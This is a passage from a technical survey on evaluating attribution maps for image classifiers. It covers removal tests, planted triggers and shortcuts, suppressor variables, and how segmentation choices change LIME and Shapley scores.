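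Blurring a map adds no information, but it may still make the map more accurate, just as averaging several noisy measurements usually gives a result closer to the truth. If a model relies on a whole wing and the map marks scattered pixels on it, a blurred map may be a better guide to the wing. However, the improved result after blurring is not evidence that the map is more accurate. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed regions may account for some of the two methods' large lead.

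### Tests that disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups and found no standard procedure for choosing among them. The choice matters because different tests favour different methods. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports results for 11 existing methods on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion area, 0.065 compared with 0.139 for Grad-CAM, but the worst insertion area, 0.154 compared with 0.563. This is probably because blacking out scattered pixels quickly ruins an image, while the network can recognise little from scattered pixels on a black background.

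Guided backpropagation has an equally mixed record. It did better than gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image. But when Hooker and colleagues removed 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet images, it did worse than both the plain gradient and a random ranking. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion do not usually agree. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperforms leading methods on existing measures.

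The result of a single test also depends on its settings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. If a model mistakes a husky for a wolf, deleting the evidence for "wolf" should lower the probability of "wolf" but may raise the probability of "husky".

Some disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how little the output falls when everything except the marked part is removed, which tests whether that part is sufficient in the earlier sense. Comprehensiveness tests whether the marked part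 is necessary by measuring how much the output falls when it is removed. The third measure, infidelity, is the squared difference between the summed scores of the altered pixels and the actual change in the output. Unlike insertion and deletion, it depends on the size of the scores.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a leash. The model adds 0.6 to the output for "dog" if at least one dog is visible and 0.3 if the leash is visible, so the output for the full photograph is 0.9.

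| Marked part | Output when only this part is visible | Output when only this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One dog | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Leash | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The dog is the better explanation by sufficiency and the leash by comprehensiveness, and neither measurement is mistaken. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" leaves the evaluator to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. The evaluator has to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. That seems right for the dogs and the leash, but it does not cover every disagreement in this section. If a network predicts the label from the shape of the holes, the measurement is faulty whatever the explanation is for.

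### Why this class and not that one

Insertion and deletion usually track one class, so they suit questions such as "Why sports car?" Elisha and colleagues classify questions by whether they concern one target by itself (pointwise) or compare it with an alternative (contrastive), and by whether the target is a single class, such as "sports car", or a group of classes, such as all cars. They propose four measures for questions that the usual tests leave out. Each measure blacks out the top 10 to 90 percent of the pixels in steps, tracks a quantity computed from the class probabilities, and takes the area under the resulting curve.

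| Measure | Example question | Quantity tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why sports car and not convertible? | Probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible", after removing the pixels that favour "convertible" |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | Mean of two numbers: the fall for "sports car" and the average rise for the other cars |
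| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | Average fall over all the cars |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | Mean of two numbers: the average fall for cars and the average rise for trucks |

If "sports car" falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the other cars rise by 0.1 on average, the CGC quantity at that step is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. CCS does not subtract the initial lead of "sports car", so in a photograph where that lead is 0.85, a map that highlights irrelevant sky can still get a high CCS. CCS is therefore better for comparing methods on the same photographs than for judging a single map.

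Elisha and colleagues tested ten combinations of method and network type on four models. Iterated Integrated Attributions came first on all four measures. This method, which three of the researchers had helped to develop, extends integrated gradients to the network's inner layers. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its CCS was 25.1, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. It also came first on ordinary deletion, which ranked the other methods in nearly the same order as the new measures did, so these results do not yet show that the new measures detect anything deletion misses.

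The method came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive measure. The researchers suspect that CDROP is at fault, and they have a reason independent of the ranking, since CDROP relies on a threshold suited to maps with many zero scores. But we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the measure or the method is to blame. The researchers also conclude from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the four measures combine probabilities differently, so their values are not on a common scale.

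### High scores by another route

A high insertion area shows only that the restored pixels can produce the output. The model may have reached the same output in a different way when given the whole image. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, and they built a method, EQO, to cause it deliberately. EQO uses gradient descent to find five nested masks that maximise the logit while leaving between 10 and 90 percent of the image visible, then averages the masks to produce the map. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, EQO's insertion area was 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of the 11 existing methods.

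To find out how the network produced these outputs, the researchers ran it on the intact image and looked at the last block of feature maps. A program switched off the feature map whose loss lowered the class probability most, then the next, until the probability was below half its original value. It then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps still off:

ρ = insertion area with the feature maps off / insertion area with all of them on

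A low ρ means that the restored pixels affect the model's output through the features that mattered for the intact image. For eight existing methods, ρ was between 0.38 and 0.46. For EQO it was 0.82, so EQO kept most of its high score when those features were switched off. Switching off the same number of random feature maps left ρ at about 0.995.

In another test, the researchers ran the optimization on black images. The ResNet-50 still predicted the requested class for 97.1 percent of the targets, so the evidence must have come from patterns that the optimization created.

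The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, sets a gradient to zero during the search for the masks if following it would move an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. The stricter version lowered the insertion area to 0.590, ρ to 0.42 and the share of successful black images to 0.1 percent.

The diagnosis has limits, most of which Zhang and McMillan acknowledge. Switching off feature maps can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the problem of unnatural images recurs inside the network. Every step of an insertion test changes the internal activations somewhat, and no value of ρ marks the point where a map becomes misleading. For a vision transformer, the researchers hid patches instead of feature maps, and ρ was 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for AttnLRP, so the check could not distinguish the two methods. The black images could distinguish them, with 99.5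 percent for EQO and 0.1 percent for the version with ClipGrad.

### Judging removal by removal

The insertion test gives RISE an advantage because RISE scores also depend on the model's output when chosen pixels are visible. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change, so a poor deletion result shows that it poorly predicts the effect of removing pixels, but it may still describe the model correctly. The impossibility theorems depend on a similar mismatch between what a score measures and what the user wants to know.

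The advantage is greater if a method optimizes the test directly. Møller and colleagues train a network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with a large insertion area. They argue that if the area measures faithfulness, optimizing it is a principled way to get good maps. EQO casts doubt on that premise, since it optimizes the same curve and gets misleading maps. Ra-NEM may be less prone to this because a single network produces the maps for all images, which leaves less room to tailor a pattern to each one. It also passes the weight randomization test, but that test does not detect rerouting.

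Whether the comparison is fair depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Someone looking for the pixels that best restore an output against a blurred background can reasonably choose the method with the largest insertion area, even if that method optimized the area. Finding out what the model used in the intact photograph requires a test that the method did not optimize. Changing the filling may not be enough. Zhang and McMillan computed the EQO maps with random solid colours and tested them with black, and EQO still came first. The deletion test did reveal the problem, since EQO's area of 0.207 was worse than that of any existing method. A model with a planted answer allows a more direct check, because researchers know in advance which pixels matter.

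## How maps do when the right answer is known

Researchers can build a known answer into an image, the training data or the network, then check whether a map highlights it. Some of these tests control only where the evidence is, so the network may still use other pixels. Others guarantee that certain pixels cannot affect the output.

### Image grids

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and made a map for one of the classes. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. They then measured the share of the map's total positive score that fell in the photograph of that class. If a map gives that photograph a total of 6 and each of the others 2, the share is 6/12, or 0.5. A map with evenly spread scores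 would get 0.25.

This test leaves some doubt about the right answer. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph can raise the logit for the other breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be correct. Rao and colleagues built a second test, DiFull, in which the network processes and classifies each photograph separately, so the other three photographs cannot influence the chosen logit. The photograph diagonally opposite the target shows the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling that class, whether or not the model used it.

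On the ordinary grid, integrated gradients and gradient times input did poorly when applied at the input pixels. Their positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but much of the gap came from the layer used. Grad-CAM normally works at the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final step of the computation. The other two methods did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them at that layer, and Grad-CAM also did poorly at earlier layers.

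LRP was the exception and did well at every layer, including the pixels. It used rules that pass back only positive contributions through most of the network. The researchers suspect this helped, since the test counts only positive scores. The results changed considerably with γ, the extra weight given to positive contributions.

Blurring also helped. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the pixels beat Grad-CAM at the last layer once the researchers blurred the scores with a window 257 pixels wide. Better results after blurring were weak evidence in the removal tests of the previous section. Here the improvement has a better explanation, because positive and negative scores cancel within the window, leaving roughly the area's net contribution. This fits the view that pixel scores mean more when added up. But each photograph in the grid is only 224 pixels wide, so the blurred map can show which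 photograph mattered and little about which part of it did.

In DiFull, all the backward-pass methods were nearly perfect, but the gradient methods could hardly fail, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by construction. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. RISE did poorly because, under random masks, it credited irrelevant photographs with the effect of the right one. Occlusion did well.

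Neither test shows whether a map highlights the right features within the correct photograph. A map could pass DiFull even if it highlighted a dog's ear when the network had used the nose. Rao, Böhle and Schiele acknowledge this limit in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, an earlier version of the study with smaller networks.

### Planted triggers

A trojan is a hidden rule trained into a network so that a particular trigger in an image produces a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted several in ImageNet classifiers. For one, they pasted a smiley emoji into a small number of training images and changed the labels to "bullfrog". After training, adding the emoji to a new image made a ResNet-50 classify it as "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time. The researchers placed the 64-by-64-pixel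 patches at random and blurred their borders so that the network could not just learn to detect a sharp edge.

They then used 16 attribution methods to compute maps for 100 images that contained a trigger, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They treated a mask with 1 for every pixel in the patch and 0 elsewhere as the right answer, and measured each map's correlation with it. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other removal methods did only slightly better than the edge detector on average.

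The measure gives low scores to some faithful maps. The network may recognise the emoji by its eyes and mouth, and a map that marked only those would not match the whole square. A map that marked exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of just 0.48 with the mask. Occlusion removes whole blocks of pixels, so its maps resemble a solid patch, and some of its lead may come from that. Still, an edge detector marks edges all over the photograph, and it is a poor sign when a method with full access to the network can't clearly outperform it.

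Casper and colleagues also point out that these conditions were favourable because the images already contained the trigger, whereas someone looking for an unknown fault may have no such image. They add that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so its success with square patches may not carry over to other faults.

### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly studied the search for an unknown fault. In each of three datasets (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs), they added a cue to the images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. A network trained on these images could learn to use the cue as a shortcut.

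To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network a shortcut model if more than 85 percent switched, and a normal model if fewer than 10 percent did, whichever cue was added. The table gives the similarity of maps for the hand X-rays, measured by SSIM. The ideal map marks only the tag.

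| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the image contains it and the model relies on it. The second row shows that they also highlight it, somewhat less, when the model does not rely on it. For the dog photographs this difference almost disappeared, and the plain gradient was closer to the ideal map for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). Some of these apparent false alarms may be partly correct, because a model counts as normal if its answer rarely switches, and a tag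 can change a logit without switching the answer.

The third row represents someone who does not suspect a tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. The figure of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion, since the two models' maps look alike. The maps from the other methods were only weakly similar, but two networks with different training can have different maps anyway. Nothing in those maps would point to a tag, because a map scores only the pixels of one image, and an untagged image has no tag pixels.

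The maps failed on the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for. A map can mark the background as important, but it cannot show that the blur is what mattered.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For the shortcut model, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Warning people beforehand about possible shortcuts did not lower the rating with SmoothGrad.

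*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes an evaluation for comparing different types of explanation. But even if explanations from shortcut models differ measurably from those of normal models, a person with one model and a few maps still has to notice something odd and work out what it is.

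### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

Researchers have used maps to find shortcuts that nobody planted. Haufe and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older kind of image classifier trained on a standard set of photographs. In some images, the maps for "horse" highlighted a corner where a line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it "horse".

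Zech and colleagues reported a similar case in 2018 with networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so a network could improve its predictions by recognising the hospital.

These cases fit the experiments with planted shortcuts. The cue was visible, it occupied its own part of the picture, and the researchers were looking at images that contained it. In the horse case, the highlighted corner suggested what to test, and the evidence that the classifier relied on the tag came from edited photographs.

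Adebayo and colleagues mention another well-known example, in which Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted this shortcut by choosing training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not.

### Suppressor variables

A tag or a patch of snow predicts the label in the training data. A suppressor variable, introduced in the first section, does not predict it at all, yet a good model uses it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a small case. Let the label *z* be +1 or −1, and let *d* be a disturbance unrelated to it, such as a change in lighting. One pixel records both and the other records only the disturbance:

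*x*₁ = *z* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*

The ideal model subtracts one from the other:

*f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*

Its weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient gives both pixels equal importance with opposite signs. But *x*₂ by itself contains no information about the label. If *z* = 1 and *d* = 3, the pixels are 4 and 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 4 and −3. A reader might take the second pixel for strong evidence against the class.

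Wilming and colleagues credit a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues with a remedy, which is to look at the pattern instead of the weights. The pattern is the covariance of each input with the model's output, and for a linear model one gets it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If *z* has variance 1 and *d* has variance *v*, then

- first pixel: (1 + *v*) × 1 + *v* × (−1) = 1
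- second pixel: *v* × 1 + *v* × (−1) = 0

The pattern is therefore (1, 0), and the suppressor gets a score of zero however strong the disturbance is.

In a more general version, the noise in the two pixels is correlated but need not be identical. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight in the best linear model is slightly larger than the informative pixel's. With other values, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large. Keeping only the highest scores therefore does not remove suppressors.

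Wilming and colleagues show that the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score in this setting. A simple version of the deletion test does too, because the model's error grows when the suppressor is missing. Highlighting a suppressor would therefore count as a success in the removal tests of the previous section. The methods that give it zero all use statistics of the training data, which no one can recover from the model alone.

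### A benchmark with suppressors in the background

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the idea to images and nonlinear models. Its 64-by-64-pixel images contain T and L shapes, each made of four blocks, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T near one corner means one class and an L near the opposite corner means the other. In another, the shapes vary in position and rotation. In a third, called XOR, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

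The background is either independent noise at every pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or a greyscale photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a background pixel next to the shape then carries information about the noise on the shape. The researchers tested 16 methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They measured, among other things, the share of the total score that falls on the shapes.

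Maps were usually worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and no method was best in every case. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods both when the shapes moved and in the XOR task. Networks that solved the same task about equally well sometimes had very different maps.

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop on smoothed noise to suppressors. Suppressors are probably part of the cause, but in three of the four tasks, all except XOR, they also changed the strength of the shapes relative to the background, so the type of noise was not the only difference. The edge filter's better result is also less impressive than it sounds, because smoothed noise has few sharp edges and the outline of the shape stands out.

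PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that apply the idea of the pattern inside a neural network, did well on the linear task and badly when the shapes moved. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a remedy called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. Then it takes training images similar to that one and computes, for each region,

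score = Cov(region, output of the linear model) / (Var(output of the linear model) + λ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the result stable. Their three-input example shows what this changes. Let *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, and let the label be the sign of *s*₁ × *s*₂. The model (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃) recovers this product exactly. If *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = −1, its gradients are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor *x*₃ gets the largest. In their simulation, PatternLocal gave the suppressor a score of almost zero on average.

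Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods on XAI-TRIS. However, it needs the training data, and each region must mean the same thing from one image to the next. The second requirement is easy to meet when every image has the same layout, but harder for ordinary photographs.

### Whether a suppressor deserves a score

The dispute behind these tests is about what "important" means. It could mean that a feature influences the model's decision, or that it is statistically related to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes these definitions and argues that a feature should have to meet the second to be called important. Haufe and colleagues formalize this by requiring that a method give a feature a significant nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the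 label.

Their argument starts from how people use maps. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure, and blood pressure also rises with age, but the disease is equally common at all ages. A good model corrects blood pressure for age, so age gets a high score. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease might then reject a sound model, and a researcher might look for an effect of age that does not exist. Similarly, a high score for an attribute such as gender may mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing gender differences from another measurement.

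On the other view, a map should show what the model uses. This follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and it underlies every test that removes pixels. As the first section noted, changing a suppressor alone changes the output. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the sensor fails at *x*₂ needs a score there.

Haufe and colleagues reply that if the lighting in the room changes, *both* pixels change and the output stays the same, so they question whether the model "uses" *x*₂ at all. But this only shows that changing the scene is different from changing one pixel. The output still changes when *x*₂ alone changes.

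The pattern can also mislead in the opposite direction, for example when a third pixel, *x*₃ = *z*, shows the label perfectly but the model ignores it.

| | *x*₁ = *z* + *d* | *x*₂ = *d* | *x*₃ = *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third pixel's pattern score is as high as the first pixel's, even though painting over the third pixel would not change the output. If someone were checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark, a score like this would wrongly suggest that it does.

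The requirement also causes problems when features interact. In the XOR task, the T is bright in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Taken literally, the requirement would forbid a method from highlighting the T, even though the task is impossible without it. The XAI-TRIS benchmark avoids this by also counting pixels that determine the label by construction. Wilming and colleagues leave a definition for interacting features to future work.

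The requirement is sensible for someone who wants to learn about a disease from a map, but too strict to apply to all attribution. A reader who wants to learn about the model has to accept that a pixel may be bright only because the model uses it to cancel noise. The reader can't distinguish such a pixel from real evidence using the map alone, and would need to look at the training data.

### Agreement with human-drawn masks

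Many studies compare maps with outlines that people drew around an object or a lesion. The outline marks what a person thinks the model should use, so agreement with it measures the map's plausibility. Unlike with a planted answer, nobody has established that the model relies on the marked area.

Cedro and Chlebus made such a comparison for five attribution methods on 11 networks, from small convolutional ones to a large vision transformer. They used photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays on which clinicians had marked the signs of COVID-19 or of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Their measure, rank accuracy, is the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a mask of *K* pixels. The baseline is the average score of a random ranking, which equals the share of the image that the mask covers.

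| Images | Average share of the image inside the mask | Rank accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The near-zero figures for pneumothorax are less alarming than they look, because the marked areas are so small that a slight shift of the highlight is enough to miss them. The COVID-19 figures are more striking because the networks separated the classes almost perfectly, yet many of their maps agreed with the clinicians little more than a random ranking would.

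Larger networks did not consistently do better. Of 90 statistical tests of the effect of size, 48 found no significant difference. In the other 42, the largest network in a family came first 11 times, and a smaller one matched or beat it 31 times. Most of the differences were small. Training on a large general dataset beforehand did not reliably help either.

Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked regions, which would be worrying in a hospital. The maps could also misrepresent what the networks use. Editing the X-rays, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs, would help distinguish these explanations. If covering the marked lesion leaves the prediction unchanged and covering something else reverses it, the problem is more likely to be in the network than in the map.

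## Scoring regions when the right grouping is unknown

Every method that scores regions must first divide the image into regions, and usually nobody knows which division suits the model. Clinicians' outlines on an X-ray, for example, make sense to people but may not suit the model. The same part of an image can get quite different scores under two reasonable segmentations.

### How LIME scores regions

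LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the classifier with a linear model fitted to masked copies of one image. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, divide the method into three steps. A segmentation algorithm splits the image into *d* regions, usually superpixels. The program then draws many random masks. Each mask is a list *z* of zeros and ones, where 1 leaves a region visible and 0 fills it with a fixed colour such as black. The program runs the classifier on every masked image and records the probability *p* of the class. Finally it fits the linear model

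*g*(*z*) = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*_d*z*_d

by choosing the numbers *b* and *w* that minimize

Σ π(*z*) × (*g*(*z*) − *p*)²

The sum is over all the masks, and *w*ᵢ is the score of region *i*. This score estimates how much showing the region adds to the probability, averaged over masks that show different combinations of the other regions.

The factor π(*z*) gives more influence to masks that hide little. Telnoff and colleagues set it to exp(−√*k*), where *k* is the number of hidden regions. But LIME rarely tests anything close to the original image. If each of 100 regions is visible with probability ½, only about one mask in 60,000 hides fewer than 30. The scores therefore mostly describe how the classifier behaves when about half the image is hidden.

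The segmentation determines which parts of the image the regression can score separately, so Telnoff and colleagues treat it as part of the explanation rather than neutral preparation. If a superpixel joins a dog's ear to a piece of wall, LIME can only give them a single shared score, however many masks it uses. The segmentation also sets the number of weights to estimate and affects how natural the masked images look.

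### The same pixel in two groupings

A grouping can even change the score of a pixel outside the group. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where each pixel is white (1) in the image and black (0) in the baseline. The output is 1 if all three pixels are white and 0 otherwise. Each pixel has a Shapley value of ⅓, because only the last pixel revealed raises the output and each is equally likely to be last.

Suppose a segmentation puts pixels 1 and 2 in one region, so that they appear and disappear together. The region and pixel 3 can then appear in only two orders, and each comes last in one of them, so each gets ½. Pixel 3's score has risen from ⅓ to ½, although the model and the image are the same. Its LIME score also rises, from ¼ to ½, if every mask has equal weight, because a unit's score is then the chance that everything else is visible.

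| | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, three separate pixels | ⅓ each | ⅓ |
| Shapley values, pixels 1 and 2 as one unit | ½ together | ½ |
| LIME, three separate pixels | ¼ each | ¼ |
| LIME, pixels 1 and 2 as one unit | ½ together | ½ |
| Integrated gradients, added up | ⅔ together | ⅓ |

Integrated gradients leaves pixel 3 at ⅓, because grouping pixels 1 and 2 does not change the path from black to white. The pair gets ⅔, the sum of their scores. The drawback of this consistency is that a region gets more credit for containing more pixels. If the output needed all 99 pixels of a region and one pixel outside it, integrated gradients would give the region 0.99 and the single pixel 0.01, even though blackening either would remove the whole output.

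Researchers score groups both ways. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, score a set of genes by adding up its genes' scores, with an adjustment for genes in several sets. LIME treats each region as a single unit from the start. A caption that gives only "the score of the ear" leaves out which method the program used.

Regrouping pixels changes their Shapley scores only if an interaction involves at least two pixels inside a region and at least one outside it. In *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, the first two pixels score 1 in total and the third scores 1, whether the first two are scored separately or as one region. A segmentation that kept every interaction inside one region would avoid the problem, but finding it requires knowing how the model combines pixels, which the explanation was supposed to reveal.

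### LIME on blood cells and scanned documents

Quickshift, the usual superpixel algorithm in LIME, treats each pixel as a point with a colour and a position, and links it to a nearby point in a denser area. SLIC starts from evenly spaced centres and assigns each pixel to the closest one, using a distance that combines colour and position. Compact-Watershed treats changes in brightness as heights in a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points.

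The choice of segmentation method can greatly affect how well LIME's top region matches the area a person would mark. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that it classified correctly, they compared LIME's top region with an area that people had marked as the sign of infection. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.52 with default Quickshift, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed.

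Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximize this overlap, so the figures show that suitable settings can produce a region people agree with, but not that the network used exactly that region. The researchers also expected Compact-Watershed to do worse where the important features are large and uneven, because it makes small regions of similar size.

Telnoff and colleagues studied the same question in scanned documents, where superpixels cut through words and columns. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort pages into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three types the model often confuses. Besides superpixels, they tried the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, a plain grid, and those boxes combined with a grid over the rest of the page. They repeated each explanation with new random masks.

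The table gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear model reproduces (*R*²), and the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Higher is better for every measure except deletion.

| Regions | Correlation between runs | *R*² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
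| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Consistency fell as the number of regions rose. LIME estimates one weight per region, so with more regions and the same number of masks, the ranking depends more on chance. This is probably why the plain grid, which has only 16 regions, is the most consistent of all, even though its regions are drawn without regard to the text. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the stability of the text boxes partly to their match with the structure of the page, but the grid's result casts doubt on that part of the explanation.

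Using fewer regions can also raise *R*². In the three-pixel example, a linear model reproduces 43 percent of the variation when each pixel is separate and 67 percent when pixels 1 and 2 form one unit. If the whole image were a single region, the model would reproduce all of the variation but would not show where the evidence is.

The removal tests favour the text boxes more clearly, but the result seems to depend heavily on how the rest of the page is treated. The boxes don't cover the space between them, so the masks presumably never hide it. Adding that space as one extra region cut the insertion area from 0.76 to 0.18. Some of the boxes' advantage may therefore come from leaving the paper visible rather than from ranking the text better.

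The boxes were most useful for exposing a shortcut. Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that reveals the document type, and earlier studies had found that obscuring the codes makes networks less accurate. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. SLIC tends to merge the small code with blank paper, which dilutes its score, so an analyst looking at the SLIC maps would probably have missed it.

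### Averaging gradients within regions

Grouping can also make gradient maps steadier. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes an ordinary gradient map, then replaces each pixel's gradient with the average over its superpixel. If the noise in the gradients is independent across pixels and equally strong in each, averaging 25 pixels divides its variance by 25.

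Gong and colleagues' main argument compares a trained network with an ideal one that had unlimited training data. Suppose the two networks' gradients differ by +3, −1, +2 and 0 at the four pixels of a region. The squared differences add up to 14. After each network's gradients are averaged over the region, the maps differ by 1 at every pixel, and the squared differences add up to 4. The reduction of 10 equals the number of pixels times the variance of the original differences, 4 × 2.5. Gong and colleagues prove that this relationship holds for every region, so averaging never increases the total squared difference between the two maps.

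The proof holds for any grouping, including a random one, and the reduction is largest when the whole image is one region. The proof compares two averaged maps, so it does not show that the averaged map is closer to the ideal network's original pixel scores.

Maps from two separately trained networks became considerably more similar after averaging within superpixels, but some of that similarity may come from the superpixel borders that both maps share. The removal tests give a better reason to prefer superpixels to arbitrary groups. For the plain gradient on ImageNet, the insertion area was 54 percent with single pixels, 63 percent with superpixels, 58 percent with squares and 43 percent with random groups. The deletion result was nearly the same for pixels and superpixels. As with blurring, though, a better result in these tests doesn't show that the map is more faithful.

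Gong and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 regions per image because very large regions reduced both stability and fidelity. Averaging within a region also cancels gradients of opposite sign. If a network detects fine stripes and has gradients of +3 on the light stripes and −3 on the dark ones, a superpixel that covers both equally scores zero.

### Regions from the model's own activations

Ordinary superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour and position alone, without using the model. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, derive the regions from the network's activations instead. Their program collects feature maps from several layers, enlarges them to the same size and stacks them, so that each pixel has a long list of activations. It then uses k-means clustering to group pixels with similar lists into a chosen number of clusters.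 Connected pixels in the same cluster form a region.

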